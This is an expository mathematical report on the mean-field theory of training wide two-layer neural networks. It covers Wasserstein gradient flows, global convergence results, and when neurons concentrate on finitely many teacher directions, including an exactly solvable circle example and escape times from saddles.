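# Mean-field analysis of gradient descent for two-layer networks: how neurons converge to a finite set of points

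## Training a wide two-layer network as the movement of a distribution

A two-layer neural network turns an input vector into a number using a single layer of hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and the network outputs the average of the neurons' results. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match known labels, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The error is not a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent can stop far from the best weights, and for most networks nobody can predict where it will stop.

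Mean-field analysis lets the number of neurons grow to infinity and tracks their distribution instead of individual neurons. The distribution gives the share of neurons in each region of weight space, and it evolves deterministically. In some problems, almost every neuron converges to one of finitely many points, usually the weight vectors of a "teacher" network that produced the labels. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, studied how wide a real network must be to behave like the infinite-width limit in such problems. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, studied the same question over unlimited training time and for more general targets.

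### The network and its loss

For an input $x\in\mathbb{R}^d$, a network of width $m$ computes

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function (the activation) and $w_i$ is the weight vector of neuron $i$. As in the 2025 paper, every $w_i$ has length one, so a neuron is a point on the unit sphere $\mathbb{S}^{d-1}$. The output weights stay fixed at $1/m$; training them as well changes the picture a good deal. The loss is the mean squared error in excess of what noise in the labels makes unavoidable:

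$$L=\mathbb{E}(f(x)-y)^2-\mathbb{E}(f^*(x)-y)^2=\mathbb{E}(f(x)-f^*(x))^2,\qquad f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x].$$

An average does not depend on the order of its terms. Swap two neurons and the network computes the same function, so all that matters is which positions neurons occupy and in what proportion. The empirical distribution $\hat\rho=\frac1m\sum_i\delta_{w_i}$ records exactly this, with $\delta_w$ standing for a unit of mass at $w$. The output becomes an integral,

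$$f_\rho(x)=\int\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\rho(w),$$

and this makes sense for any probability distribution $\rho$ on the sphere, including smooth ones that no finite network can realise. Multiplying out the square gives

$$L(\rho)=\mathbb{E}f^*(x)^2-2\int F(w)\,d\rho(w)+\iint K(w,w')\,d\rho(w)\,d\rho(w'),$$

$$F(w)=\mathbb{E}[y\,\sigma(w\cdot x)],\qquad K(w,w')=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w'\cdot x)].$$

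$F$ measures how well a neuron's output correlates with the labels. The kernel $K$ measures how far two neurons duplicate each other.

### The velocity of one neuron

Differentiating the loss with respect to a single weight vector gives

$$-\nabla_{w_i}L=\frac2m\Big(\nabla F(w_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j}\nabla_{w}K(w_i,w_j)\Big).$$

Three adjustments turn this into the standard velocity. The factor $1/m$ appears because one neuron supplies only that fraction of the output, and multiplying by $m$ lets each neuron move at a speed that does not vanish as the network widens. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, describe this scaling as giving each particle a mass of $1/m$. The factor 2 simply goes, which amounts to running the flow at half speed. And since a neuron has to stay on the sphere, the projection $P_w=I-ww^\top$ removes the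 part of the motion that points off it. What remains is

$$\nu(w,\rho)=P_w\Big(\nabla F(w)-\int\nabla_wK(w,w')\,d\rho(w')\Big).$$

The first term is an attraction towards positions that correlate with the labels. The second is a repulsion from positions that other neurons already cover. Written with the definitions of $F$ and $K$, the same velocity reads

$$\nu(w,\rho)=P_w\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(x)-f_\rho(x))\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x\big],$$

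so the network's remaining error drives every neuron, and attraction and repulsion cancel once the network fits the target.

Signs and time scales differ between papers, which matters when comparing convergence times. From here on, this report follows the convention of Glasgow and Bruna, who print the velocity as above. Glasgow and colleagues (2025) print it with both signs reversed, which would move neurons in the direction that increases the loss. Their equation for the distribution also has a reversed sign, so that equation still describes descent. Their later definitions fit descent too, so this looks like a notational slip that doesn't affect the results. Their time scale is the same as Glasgow and Bruna's. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, keep the factor 2, so (with their step-size schedule set to one) a time $T$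 in their paper is $2T$ here. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, put a factor ½ in front of the loss and get the same velocity as above.

### The flow of the whole population

Let $\rho_0$ be the distribution from which the initial neurons come, for instance the uniform distribution on the sphere. The flow map $\xi_t$ sends a neuron's starting position to its position at time $t$:

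$$\frac{d}{dt}\xi_t(w)=\nu(\xi_t(w),\rho_t),\qquad \xi_0(w)=w.$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the distribution of $\xi_t(w)$ when $w$ is a random draw from $\rho_0$ (the "push-forward" of $\rho_0$). The definition is circular on purpose. Each neuron moves in a field that the whole population generates, and the population consists of the neurons so moved. One can also leave individual paths aside and track the mass in each region, which gives the continuity equation

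$$\partial_t\rho_t+\nabla\cdot\big(\nu(\cdot,\rho_t)\,\rho_t\big)=0.$$

This equation means that the mass in a region changes only by what flows across its boundary. The empirical distribution of a finite network's neurons also solves the equation, in the weak sense appropriate to point masses. It differs from the mean-field solution only because it starts from $m$ sampled points instead of from $\rho_0$ itself. The problem of finite width is to determine how fast the two solutions diverge.

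For smooth activations, one can solve the equation for $\xi_t$ backwards in time, so two neurons with different starting points never meet in finite time. A population that starts spread over the sphere can therefore concentrate on finitely many points only in the limit $t\to\infty$.

The continuity equation is also a steepest descent, provided one measures distance between distributions by the cost of moving mass. The squared Wasserstein distance $W_2^2(\rho,\rho')$ is the smallest possible total of mass times squared distance travelled, over all ways of rearranging $\rho$ into $\rho'$. On the clock used here, a short step of length $\tau$ solves approximately

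$$\rho_{t+\tau}\approx\arg\min_\rho\Big\{L(\rho)+\frac1\tau W_2^2(\rho,\rho_t)\Big\}.$$

So the population lowers the loss as much as it can while paying for transport, hence the name Wasserstein gradient flow. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, checks the simplest case: when all the mass sits at one point, the step is an ordinary (implicit) gradient step for that point. The loss falls at a rate that depends only on how fast the neurons are moving:

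$$\frac{d}{dt}L(\rho_t)=-2\int\|\nu(w,\rho_t)\|^2\,d\rho_t(w).$$

It never rises, and it stalls exactly when every neuron is at rest.

### Convex in the distribution, not in the weights

The output $f_\rho$ is linear in $\rho$ and the loss is quadratic in the output. For any two distributions and any $s$ between 0 and 1,

$$L((1-s)\rho+s\rho')=(1-s)L(\rho)+sL(\rho')-s(1-s)\,\mathbb{E}(f_\rho(x)-f_{\rho'}(x))^2,$$

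so the loss is convex in the distribution. It is not convex in the weights. Suppose the weight vectors $a$ and $b$ together fit the target perfectly. The networks $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ both have zero loss, but moving each neuron of the first halfway to its counterpart in the second puts both at the same midpoint, and a doubled neuron generally fits nothing. Mixing the two networks as distributions does no harm at all, because they are the same distribution.

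Gradient descent is not guaranteed to succeed, even on a very wide network. Mei and colleagues explain why by comparing the neurons to the particles of a gas. Moving along the straight line from $\rho$ to $\rho'$ means removing mass in one place and creating it in another, but particles have to travel through the space in between. If the population occupies two disjoint regions over some period, the share in each stays constant, no matter how much a transfer between them would lower the loss.

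The condition for the flow to be at rest is much weaker than the condition for optimality. The potential at $w$ is $U(w)=-F(w)+\int K(w,w')\,d\rho(w')$, so $\nu=-P_w\nabla U$. The flow is at rest when the gradient of $U$ along the sphere is zero at every occupied position. The distribution is a global minimiser when every occupied position minimises $U$ over the whole sphere. The simplest example of the difference is a population whose neurons all start at one point, which moves as a single neuron forever, whatever the width.

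Mei and colleagues also simulated a case in which training can fail. They trained a network of 800 neurons to distinguish two Gaussian clouds in 320 dimensions with the same centre but different spreads, using an activation that dips before it rises. Two random starts that differed only in the scale of the initial weights ended in different states, one with low error and one with high error. The limiting equation, reduced to one dimension by symmetry, reproduced both outcomes. The high-error outcome is therefore a property of the infinite-width flow, and adding neurons would not prevent it.

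### Teachers, atoms and Hermite polynomials

In the teacher-student setting the target is itself a network of the same kind, $f^*=f_{\rho^*}$ for some target distribution $\rho^*$. The case of most interest has finitely many teachers:

$$\rho^*=\sum_{j=1}^k p_j\,\delta_{w_j^*},\qquad p_j>0,\quad \sum_j p_j=1.$$

A distribution of this form is atomic. Its atoms are the point masses, and the positions $w_j^*$ are its support points. The attraction now comes from the same kernel as the repulsion, since $F(w)=\int K(w,w')\,d\rho^*(w')$, and so

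$$\nu(w,\rho)=P_w\nabla_w\int K(w,w')\,d(\rho^*-\rho)(w'),\qquad L(\rho)=\iint K\,d(\rho-\rho^*)\,d(\rho-\rho^*).$$

Teacher neurons attract each student neuron and the other student neurons repel it, both according to the same law. Glasgow and Bruna point out that this loss is a distance between distributions called the kernel mean discrepancy (or maximum mean discrepancy), so their results also apply to particle methods for that distance.

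When the inputs are standard Gaussian, Hermite polynomials make the kernel explicit. These are the polynomials that are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution: $\mathrm{He}_1(z)=z$, $\mathrm{He}_2(z)=z^2-1$, $\mathrm{He}_3(z)=z^3-3z$, $\mathrm{He}_4(z)=z^4-6z^2+3$, and so on, with $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{He}_j(z)\mathrm{He}_k(z)]$ equal to $k!$ if $j=k$ and to zero otherwise. Put $h_k=\mathrm{He}_k/\sqrt{k!}$ and expand the activation as $\sigma=\sum_kc_kh_k$. For unit vectors one then has

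$$K(w,w')=\sum_kc_k^2\,(w\cdot w')^k.$$

The interaction between two neurons depends only on the angle between them. The target's information exponent $k^*$ is the lowest positive degree in its expansion, and it controls how flat the start of training is. For a single teacher $w^*$, the pull on a neuron with inner product $s=w\cdot w^*$ begins with the term $k^*c_{k^*}^2s^{k^*-1}$. A random unit vector in high dimension is nearly orthogonal to the teacher, with $|s|$ around $1/\sqrt d$, so the initial pull is of order $d^{-(k^*-1)/2}$.

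With $\sigma=h_4$ and one teacher, gradient descent is trapped if the neurons are spread evenly over the equator, the set of unit vectors orthogonal to $w^*$. The attraction is proportional to $s^3$, which is zero there. The repulsion has no component towards the teacher, and within the equator it cancels by symmetry. No neuron moves, and the loss stays at $1+3/(d^2-1)$, slightly higher than that of a network that outputs zero. The example is less artificial than it looks, because a random start lies close to this equator.

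### The four founding papers

Four groups arrived at this description independently in 2018. Others had already noticed the convexity, and Chizat and Bach credit Nitanda and Suzuki (2017) with treating the neurons as a discretised measure. The four groups added a theory of the limit and, to different degrees, of what training achieves there.

Mei and colleagues studied stochastic gradient descent that uses each training example once, and proved explicit bounds on how far the network deviates from the limiting equation. The bounds are useful when the number of neurons is large compared with the number of parameters per neuron, though they grow exponentially with training time. They proved general convergence only for descent with added noise. For noiseless descent, they gave examples and analyzed the stability of point masses.

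Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, who came from statistical physics, derived both the limit and the size of the fluctuations around it. In their analysis, the size of the final squared error depends on the width, not the dimension. They used formal asymptotic arguments that they expected others could make rigorous. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019, first circulated in 2018), proved the law of large numbers without assuming in advance that the network's gradients are bounded. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and found that the histograms of trained parameters were nearly identical at 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 hidden units.

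Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden also wrote the dynamics in terms of the output alone, and their equation shows what separates this limit from its better-known rival. It reads

$$\partial_tf_t(x)=-\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[M_t(x,x')\,(f_t(x')-f^*(x'))\big],$$

where the positive semi-definite kernel $M_t$ depends on where the neurons are at time $t$. In the kernel or "lazy" regime, which arises when the output carries a factor $1/\sqrt m$ instead of $1/m$, each neuron barely moves, $M_t$ keeps its initial value, and training reduces to regression with a fixed kernel. As Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, put it in their review, features change little in that regime, so no neuron ever travels to a teacher.

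### Global convergence, if the flow converges

Chizat and Bach went furthest on the question of what noiseless training achieves. They let neurons range over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ ($d\ge2$), with $\Phi(u)$ the function that a neuron with parameters $u$ contributes, and minimise $R(\int\Phi\,d\mu)+\int V\,d\mu$ over non-negative measures $\mu$, where $R$ is a convex loss and $V$ an optional penalty. Their first theorem has these hypotheses:

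- $\Phi$ and $V$ are positively 2-homogeneous, so scaling a neuron's parameters by $\lambda>0$ multiplies its contribution by $\lambda^2$.
- $R$, $\Phi$ and $V$ satisfy smoothness conditions, including one of "Sard type" that excludes pathological functions and that they consider unimportant in practice.
- The support of the initial distribution lies in a ball of radius $r_b$ and separates the sphere of some smaller radius $r_a>0$ from the sphere of radius $r_b$, meaning that every continuous path from one to the other crosses the support.

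If the Wasserstein gradient flow from such a start converges in $W_2$ to some $\mu_\infty$, then $\mu_\infty$ is a global minimiser. A companion theorem covers neurons of the form $a\,\phi(\theta)$ with a trained output weight $a$ and bounded $\phi$, such as sigmoid units. In this case, the support of the initial distribution must separate large negative output weights from large positive ones. It does so if all output weights start at zero and the inner parameters $\theta$ are spread over their whole domain.

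Training can escape a measure that is not optimal because the potential there is negative in some direction. Homogeneity makes the potential more negative further out in that direction, so a neuron pointing that way grows and gains influence over the output. The separation condition guarantees that some neurons always point that way. No finite set of neurons can separate two spheres, so the condition can hold only at infinite width.

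The theorem assumes that the gradient flow converges. Chizat and Bach considered non-convergence unexpected but could not rule it out, and they give neither a convergence time nor a sufficient width. Their experiments were encouraging about the width needed. With a ReLU target of four neurons in two dimensions, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100. The ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$, fits the theorem only after a change of parameters, because its kink leaves the gradient flow undefined. Later summaries tend to be less precise about the theorem's conditions. Peyré states the result for ReLU with any initial distribution that has a density, but a density concentrated on a small ball away from the origin does not satisfy the separation condition.

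In May 2026, *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extended the analysis to a wider class of models by replacing exact homogeneity with escape regions. An escape region is a set of parameters, containing an open set, in which the potential stays below some $-\eta<0$ along every path that starts there, as long as the population remains near a given non-optimal measure. Inside it, the squared norm of a neuron's output weight grows at a rate of at least $2\eta$. If the initial distribution has full support, a positive share of neurons lies in the region, so the average squared norm grows without limit, which contradicts convergence in $W_2$. The main difficulty is constructing these regions. Petit and colleagues do so for smooth relatives of ReLU such as GELU and SiLU, for networks with vector outputs, and for a single softmax attention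 layer with many heads, under regularity or non-degeneracy conditions that are not always easy to check. They also allow Gaussian initialization and repair the proof of one of Chizat and Bach's propositions. Their conclusion still assumes that the flow converges.

Neither theorem covers the network defined at the start of this section. In both, the escape requires a neuron to grow without bound, which a neuron on the unit sphere with a fixed output weight cannot do. Global optimality also would not determine where the neurons end up, because different distributions can compute the same function. For example, with $\sigma=h_2$, neurons spread evenly over the whole sphere and neurons divided equally among $d$ orthogonal directions both produce $(\|x\|^2/d-1)/\sqrt2$. The first distribution is smooth and the second is atomic, but they have the same loss.

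## When the limiting distribution consists of finitely many points

### No atoms at any finite time

Neurons with a smooth activation never meet in finite time, so all the mass at a point at time $t$ came from one starting point. If the starting distribution has no atoms, that starting point has no mass, so no atom forms in finite time.

The derivative of the flow map shows how close neurons can come to meeting. Write $J_t(w)$ for the derivative of $\xi_t$ at $w$, which measures how a small shift in a neuron's starting position changes its position at time $t$. As Glasgow and colleagues note, it solves a linear equation,

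$$\frac{d}{dt}J_t(w)=D_t(w)\,J_t(w),\qquad J_0(w)=P_w.$$

Here $D_t(w)$ is the local Hessian, the derivative of the neuron's velocity with respect to its own position. As long as $D_t$ stays bounded, $J_t$ can shrink exponentially but cannot collapse in finite time.

Smoothness matters here because it limits how fast a neuron can move near its resting point. A neuron that moves towards a resting point with speed $v(r)$ at distance $r$ needs time $\int_0^{r_0}dr/v(r)$ to arrive from distance $r_0$. In a smooth velocity field $v(r)\le Cr$, so the integral is infinite and the neuron does not arrive in finite time. *Infinite-time concentration in Aggregation--Diffusion equations with a given potential* (2021) applies this test, the Osgood condition, to particles in a fixed potential. Singular forces can produce a point mass immediately. *Characterization of radially symmetric finite time blowup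 in multidimensional aggregation equations* (2012) proves this for some starting densities with a spike at the origin, when particles attract one another with a force proportional to $|x|^{\alpha-1}$, where $\alpha<2$.

Whether the population converges to an atomic distribution as $t\to\infty$ depends on how one measures distance. A narrow peak is close to a point mass in Wasserstein distance, because its mass only has to move a short way to reach the point. Total variation distance compares how much mass two distributions give to the same sets, and in this distance $\rho_t$ stays as far as possible from every atomic distribution, however long training lasts.

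### When each neuron has a limit position

A loss that tends to zero does not show that individual neurons settle down. They could keep drifting among positions that fit the target equally well. Glasgow and Bruna rule this out under a condition on the speed of convergence. With $L_t=L(\rho_t)$, they assume smoothness and

$$S=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{L_t}\,dt<\infty.$$

Then almost every neuron has a limit position $\xi_\infty(w)$, the population converges in $W_2$ to the distribution $\rho_\infty$ of these positions, and $f_{\rho_\infty}=f^*$.

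The proof bounds how far neurons travel. Let $B(t)$ be the root-mean-square speed of the population, so that $dL_t/dt=-2B(t)^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average distance a neuron covers between times $k$ and $k+1$ is at most

$$\Big(\int_k^{k+1}B(t)^2\,dt\Big)^{1/2}=\sqrt{\tfrac12(L_k-L_{k+1})}\le\sqrt{L_k}.$$

The loss never rises, so the sum of these terms is at most $\sqrt{L_0}+S$. The average path length is therefore finite, which means that almost every neuron follows a path of finite length and converges to a point.

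Glasgow and Bruna add that the weaker condition $L_t=O(t^{-c})$ for some $c>1$ is enough. The same argument over the interval from $T$ to $2T$ gives an average distance of order $T^{(1-c)/2}$, and the sum of these distances over repeated doublings of $T$ is finite.

Their lemma does not cover every case in which atoms are expected. For a single teacher with information exponent $k^*\ge4$, Glasgow and colleagues bound the time needed to bring the loss down to $\delta^2$, and the bound grows like $\delta^{-(k^*-1)}$. For $k^*=4$ this corresponds to a loss of order $t^{-2/3}$, which decays too slowly for the lemma to apply, so the analysis has to track the neurons directly.

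### A finite integral rules out atoms

The integral $S$ also decides whether atoms are possible. Glasgow and Bruna prove that the local Hessian satisfies

$$\|D_t(w)\|\le C\sqrt{L_t}$$

for every neuron, with a constant $C$ that depends on the smoothness of the kernel. The reason is that the network's remaining error, $f^*-f_{\rho_t}$, drives all motion. As the error disappears, so does the difference in velocity between neighbouring neurons.

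A short derivation from this bound gives the criterion. Let $r_t$ be the distance along the sphere between two neurons at time $t$. The bound applies everywhere on the sphere, so $|dr_t/dt|\le C\sqrt{L_t}\,r_t$, and hence

$$r_0\exp\Big(-C\int_0^t\sqrt{L_s}\,ds\Big)\le r_t\le r_0\exp\Big(C\int_0^t\sqrt{L_s}\,ds\Big).$$

If $S$ is finite, the distance between two neurons never falls below $e^{-CS}$ times its initial value. Neurons that start at different positions therefore have different limit positions, and if the initial distribution has no atoms, the limiting distribution has none either.

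An atomic limit therefore requires $\int_0^\infty\sqrt{L_t}\,dt=\infty$. A loss of order $t^{-c}$ with $c>2$ makes this integral finite, so the loss cannot fall faster than about $t^{-2}$ if the limit is atomic. In particular, it cannot converge to zero exponentially. For power-law losses, the lemma on limit positions covers an atomic limit only if $1<c\le2$.

If the integral is finite, the two inequalities above also hold in the limit, so $\xi_\infty$ stretches or compresses distances by a factor of at most $e^{CS}$. If the initial distribution is uniform on $\mathbb{S}^{d-1}$, the limit has a density between $e^{-(d-1)CS}$ and $e^{(d-1)CS}$ times the uniform one, so it cannot be concentrated on a curve or leave any region of the sphere empty. For the limit to have several atoms, the map must instead collapse whole regions to points and separate neurons that started arbitrarily close together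 on the border between two regions.

The derivation has a limited scope:

- It needs a kernel with enough derivatives. With Gaussian inputs and unit weight vectors, the ReLU kernel is smooth except for a term proportional to the cube of the angle between two neurons. That is regular enough to prevent atoms at finite times, but not for the bound on $D_t$.
- It needs fixed output weights. If they train as well, influence over the output can grow at one position and fade at another without any neuron travelling.
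- It excludes regularisers. A penalty on the weights can go on pushing neurons together after the error has gone.

The criterion also restricts only the limiting distribution. Distances can shrink by a factor $\varepsilon$ only if the integral is at least $\log(1/\varepsilon)/C$, so the distribution can still have very narrow peaks when the integral is finite.

Glasgow and Bruna's main theorem on finite-width networks assumes that $S$ is finite, so it never applies when the population starts from an atomless distribution and converges to an atomic one. In a separate remark, they give a weaker guarantee for decay at exactly the rate $t^{-2}$.

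### An exactly solvable case on the circle

A two-dimensional example shows that the rate $t^{-2}$ does occur. Take inputs spread evenly over the circle of radius $\sqrt2$ and the quadratic activation $\sigma(z)=z^2-1$. A neuron at angle $\theta$ then responds to an input at angle $\varphi$ with $\cos2(\theta-\varphi)$. Let the target be $r\cos2\varphi$, which is $r$ times the output of a teacher at angle 0. Starting from neurons spread evenly over the circle, the network computes $z_t\cos2\varphi$, where $z_t$ is the average of $\cos2\theta$ over the neurons. The loss is $\frac12(r-z_t)^2$, and each neuron moves according to

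$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-(r-z_t)\sin2\theta.$$

This equation gives $\tan\theta_t=\lambda_t\tan\theta_0$ with the same factor $\lambda_t$ for every neuron. For an even start, $\lambda_t=(1-z_t)/(1+z_t)$, and the whole problem reduces to

$$\frac{dz_t}{dt}=(r-z_t)(1-z_t^2),\qquad z_0=0.$$

The density of neurons is highest at the teacher and its opposite, where it is $1/\lambda_t$ times the uniform density, and lowest halfway between them, where it is $\lambda_t$ times the uniform density. The outcome depends on the strength $r$ of the target:

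| Strength $r$ | Limit distribution | Final loss | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/2$ | Smooth, between 1/3 and 3 times uniform | 0 | Loss falls like $e^{-3t/2}$ |
| $1$ | Half at the teacher, half at its opposite | 0 | Loss falls like $1/(8t^2)$ |
| $2$ | Half at the teacher, half at its opposite | $1/2$ | Distances near the teacher shrink like $e^{-2t}$ |

For $r=1$ the integral of $\sqrt{L_t}$ grows like $\log t$, so it diverges. The distribution stays smooth throughout. At $t=100$ the density at the teacher is about 395 times the uniform density, and the root-mean-square angle between a neuron and the nearer of the two points is about 3.4 degrees. The two neurons that start at right angles to the teacher never move, which is why the lemma on limit positions cannot guarantee that every neuron ends at an atom.

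When $r=2$, the network cannot fit the target, because its output is an average over neurons and can never exceed what a single neuron can output. The unfitted half of the target keeps driving the neurons toward their limit even when they are all close to it, so atoms form exponentially fast. This is consistent with the criterion, because the loss levels off at $1/2$ and the integral is therefore infinite.

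### Whether the target determines the neurons

The case $r=1/2$ shows that neurons need not converge to the teachers even when the loss goes to zero. A teacher network with three quarters of its mass at angle 0 and one quarter at a right angle to it computes exactly $\frac12\cos2\varphi$. These teachers are atomic, but the limit $\rho_\infty$ is smooth. Zero loss guarantees only that $\rho_\infty$ computes the same function as the teachers. It guarantees that the neurons end up at the teachers only if no other distribution computes that function, a property called identifiability.

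For Gaussian inputs, the Hermite expansion of the kernel makes the condition explicit:

$$L(\rho)=\sum_kc_k^2\,\Big\|\int w^{\otimes k}\,d\rho(w)-\int w^{\otimes k}\,d\rho^*(w)\Big\|^2,$$

where $w^{\otimes k}$ is the array of all products of $k$ coordinates of $w$. A network fits the target exactly when its neurons have the same moments as the teachers in every degree $k$ that the activation contains, meaning every $k$ with $c_k\neq0$.

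The quadratic activation $h_2$ has only a degree-2 component, so the output is determined by the second-moment matrix $M=\int ww^\top d\rho(w)$. For two orthogonal teachers with equal mass, $M$ is half the identity on the plane they span. Any other pair of orthogonal directions in that plane, again with equal mass, gives the same matrix, as does an even spread over the circle through the teachers. A uniform start and $M$ are both unchanged by rotations of this plane, so the distribution of neurons keeps this symmetry throughout gradient descent and cannot concentrate on the teachers. If the loss goes to zero, the neurons end up spread evenly over the circle.

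A single teacher $w^*$ is different even for $h_2$. A perfect fit requires the average of $(w\cdot w^*)^2$ to equal 1, so every neuron must sit at $w^*$ or $-w^*$. The same idea works for several teachers if the activation contains a high enough degree. Suppose there are $n$ teachers, no two of them on the same line through the origin, and consider

$$q(w)=\prod_{j=1}^n\big(1-(w\cdot w_j^*)^2\big).$$

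On the sphere, $q$ is never negative and is zero only at the points $\pm w_j^*$. Its average over the neurons depends only on moments of even degree up to $2n$. For unit vectors, the moments of one even degree determine those of all lower even degrees, because summing over a repeated index gives a factor of $\|w\|^2=1$. So if the activation contains some even degree of at least $2n$, every distribution that fits the target gives $q$ the same average as the teachers do, which is zero. All its neurons must therefore be at the points $\pm w_j^*$. The same argument with the $j$-th factor removed from $q$ shows that the total mass at $\pm w_j^*$ matches that of the teachers.

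The degree $2n$ is sufficient but not always necessary. For orthogonal teachers, $1-\sum_j(w\cdot w_j^*)^4$ can replace $q$, so degree 4 is enough for any number of teachers.

When the teachers are identifiable, the limit requires no condition on how fast the loss falls. The sphere is compact, so the distribution always converges along some sequence of times, and if the loss tends to zero, every such limit must consist of the teachers. The criterion above then implies that, for smooth kernels, fixed output weights and an atomless initial distribution, the loss cannot fall faster than about $t^{-2}$ when there are finitely many identifiable teachers.

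If the activation is even, $\sigma(z)=\sigma(-z)$, so neurons at $w$ and $-w$ compute the same function. The target then determines the total mass on each pair of opposite points but not how that mass is split between them. The initialization determines the split, and a uniform initialization gives each point half. Glasgow and colleagues assume an even activation in their single-teacher theorem because, without it, neurons that start where $w\cdot w^*<0$ may get stuck there, and then about half of the population never reaches the teacher. With an even activation, those neurons go to $-w^*$ and contribute just as much, so "convergence to the teacher" means convergence to the two points $w^*$ and $-w^*$.

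*Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (Xodarev, 2025) contains two more general theorems for noisy training with trained output weights, but neither is valid. According to its identifiability theorem, two distributions of neurons compute the same function only if they agree after merging neurons that individually compute the same function. But a neuron with output weight 1 computes the same function as an even mixture of two neurons with the same input weights and output weights $1/2$ and $3/2$, even though no two of these three neurons individually compute the same function. The proof misapplies the Stone–Weierstrass approximation theorem, because that step needs information about products of neuron outputs, and equality of the network functions gives information only about averages of those outputs.

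In the other theorem, Xodarev claims that the long-time limit has finitely many atoms after equivalent neurons are merged in the same way. But the entropy term gives the limit a density, as Xodarev correctly notes in a remark just before the theorem. Merging removes at most a scaling or a sign, so it cannot turn a density into point masses.

### Targets spread over a curve or a region

Many targets have no atomic solution. Glasgow and colleagues mention teachers spread over a manifold, such as a circle, and targets $\varphi(w^*\cdot x)$ whose function $\varphi$ differs from the network's activation $\sigma$. Their main theorem excludes both, because it assumes that every neuron near a teacher is pulled towards it, whichever side the neuron is on. This cannot hold along a continuous curve of teachers, where neighbouring positions are equally good. A mismatch between $\varphi$ and $\sigma$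 does not always prevent atoms. In the circle example, doubling the target still left all the neurons at two points, while halving it produced a smooth limit.

Limits on curves also differ from smooth densities because, by the density bounds above, they require an infinite integral, just as atomic limits do. In simulations on the ordinary two-dimensional sphere, Glasgow and Bruna found that the loss for a singular target went to zero too slowly to meet their condition, while the loss for smooth targets fell fast enough. They used the ReLU kernel, so the derivation does not strictly apply, but the pattern agrees with it.

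For smooth targets, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* that the population does not concentrate, even in the limit. Their main setting is a family of kernels on the torus. They assume that the starting and target densities are smooth and bounded away from zero, and the start is already close to the target. The population's Sobolev norm, a measure of smoothness, then stays bounded for all time, and the population converges at a polynomial rate that depends on how smooth the two densities are.

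## How neurons travel from a random start to a teacher

With one teacher and an even activation, neurons end up at $w^*$ or $-w^*$, but they spend most of the training time far from both points. A random neuron starts almost orthogonal to the teacher, where the pull is weakest. The neurons that start closest to orthogonal determine how long the network takes to converge.

### The alignment equation

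With Gaussian inputs and the activation $\sigma=h_k$ for even $k$, the target is $f^*(x)=h_k(w^*\cdot x)$, which has information exponent $k$. This target is a single-index model, meaning that it depends on the input through a single direction. A neuron's alignment with the teacher is $\alpha=|w\cdot w^*|$. If the neurons start uniformly distributed, their distribution stays symmetric about the teacher's axis, so the speed at which a neuron turns towards the teacher depends only on $\alpha$ and time.

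The kernel is $(w\cdot w')^k$, so the teacher's attraction contributes $k\alpha^{k-1}(1-\alpha^2)$ to $d\alpha/dt$, where the factor $1-\alpha^2$ comes from the projection onto the sphere. For the repulsion, consider a second neuron with alignment $\beta$. Its inner product with the first is $\pm\alpha\beta$ plus a term from the directions orthogonal to the teacher, and in high dimension this term is usually of order $1/\sqrt d$. Without it, the second neuron acts like a teacher of strength $\beta^k$ with the sign reversed. Averaging over the population gives

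$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx k\,\alpha^{k-1}(1-\alpha^2)\,R_t,\qquad R_t=1-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[\alpha^k].$$

The residual $R_t$ is close to 1 at the start and falls to 0 as the network fits the target. To the same accuracy, $L(\rho_t)\approx R_t^2$, so $R_t$ is also the root-mean-square error. An activation with several Hermite components adds one such term per degree, and the lowest degree dominates while $\alpha$ is small.

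The constants depend on the scaling of the activation. Glasgow and colleagues use unnormalised Hermite polynomials, and everything below happens 24 times faster with their $\mathrm{He}_4$ than with $h_4$.

### A start close to a saddle

A random neuron's initial alignment behaves like the absolute value of a Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, so most neurons start close to the equator, where $\alpha=0$ and the velocity vanishes for every $k\ge2$. The equator is a saddle. Moving a neuron towards the teacher lowers the loss, but for $k=4$ the loss's first three derivatives in that direction are zero.

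While $\alpha$ is small and the residual is 1, the equation says that $\alpha^{-(k-2)}$ decreases at the constant rate $k(k-2)$. For $k\ge3$ a neuron therefore escapes after a time of about

$$t_{\rm esc}\approx\frac{1}{k(k-2)\,\alpha_0^{k-2}}.$$

For $k=4$ this is $1/(8\alpha_0^2)$. In $d=32$ dimensions a typical neuron has $\alpha_0=1/\sqrt{32}\approx0.18$ and takes about 4 time units to escape. The escape is slow at first and then fast. With the factor $1-\alpha^2$ included, the neuron takes 3.2 units to double its initial alignment and only 1.3 more to reach an alignment of 0.9.

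A neuron with a tenth of the typical alignment takes about 400 units of time to escape, while one with three times the typical alignment takes 0.4. Roughly 8% of neurons start with less than a tenth of the typical alignment. Fast neurons cannot compensate for slow ones, because each neuron contributes the same fixed share of the output. Glasgow and colleagues simulated $\mathrm{He}_4$ in 32 dimensions and plotted the alignment of every neuron. They identify the differences between neurons as a key difficulty for information exponents above 2.

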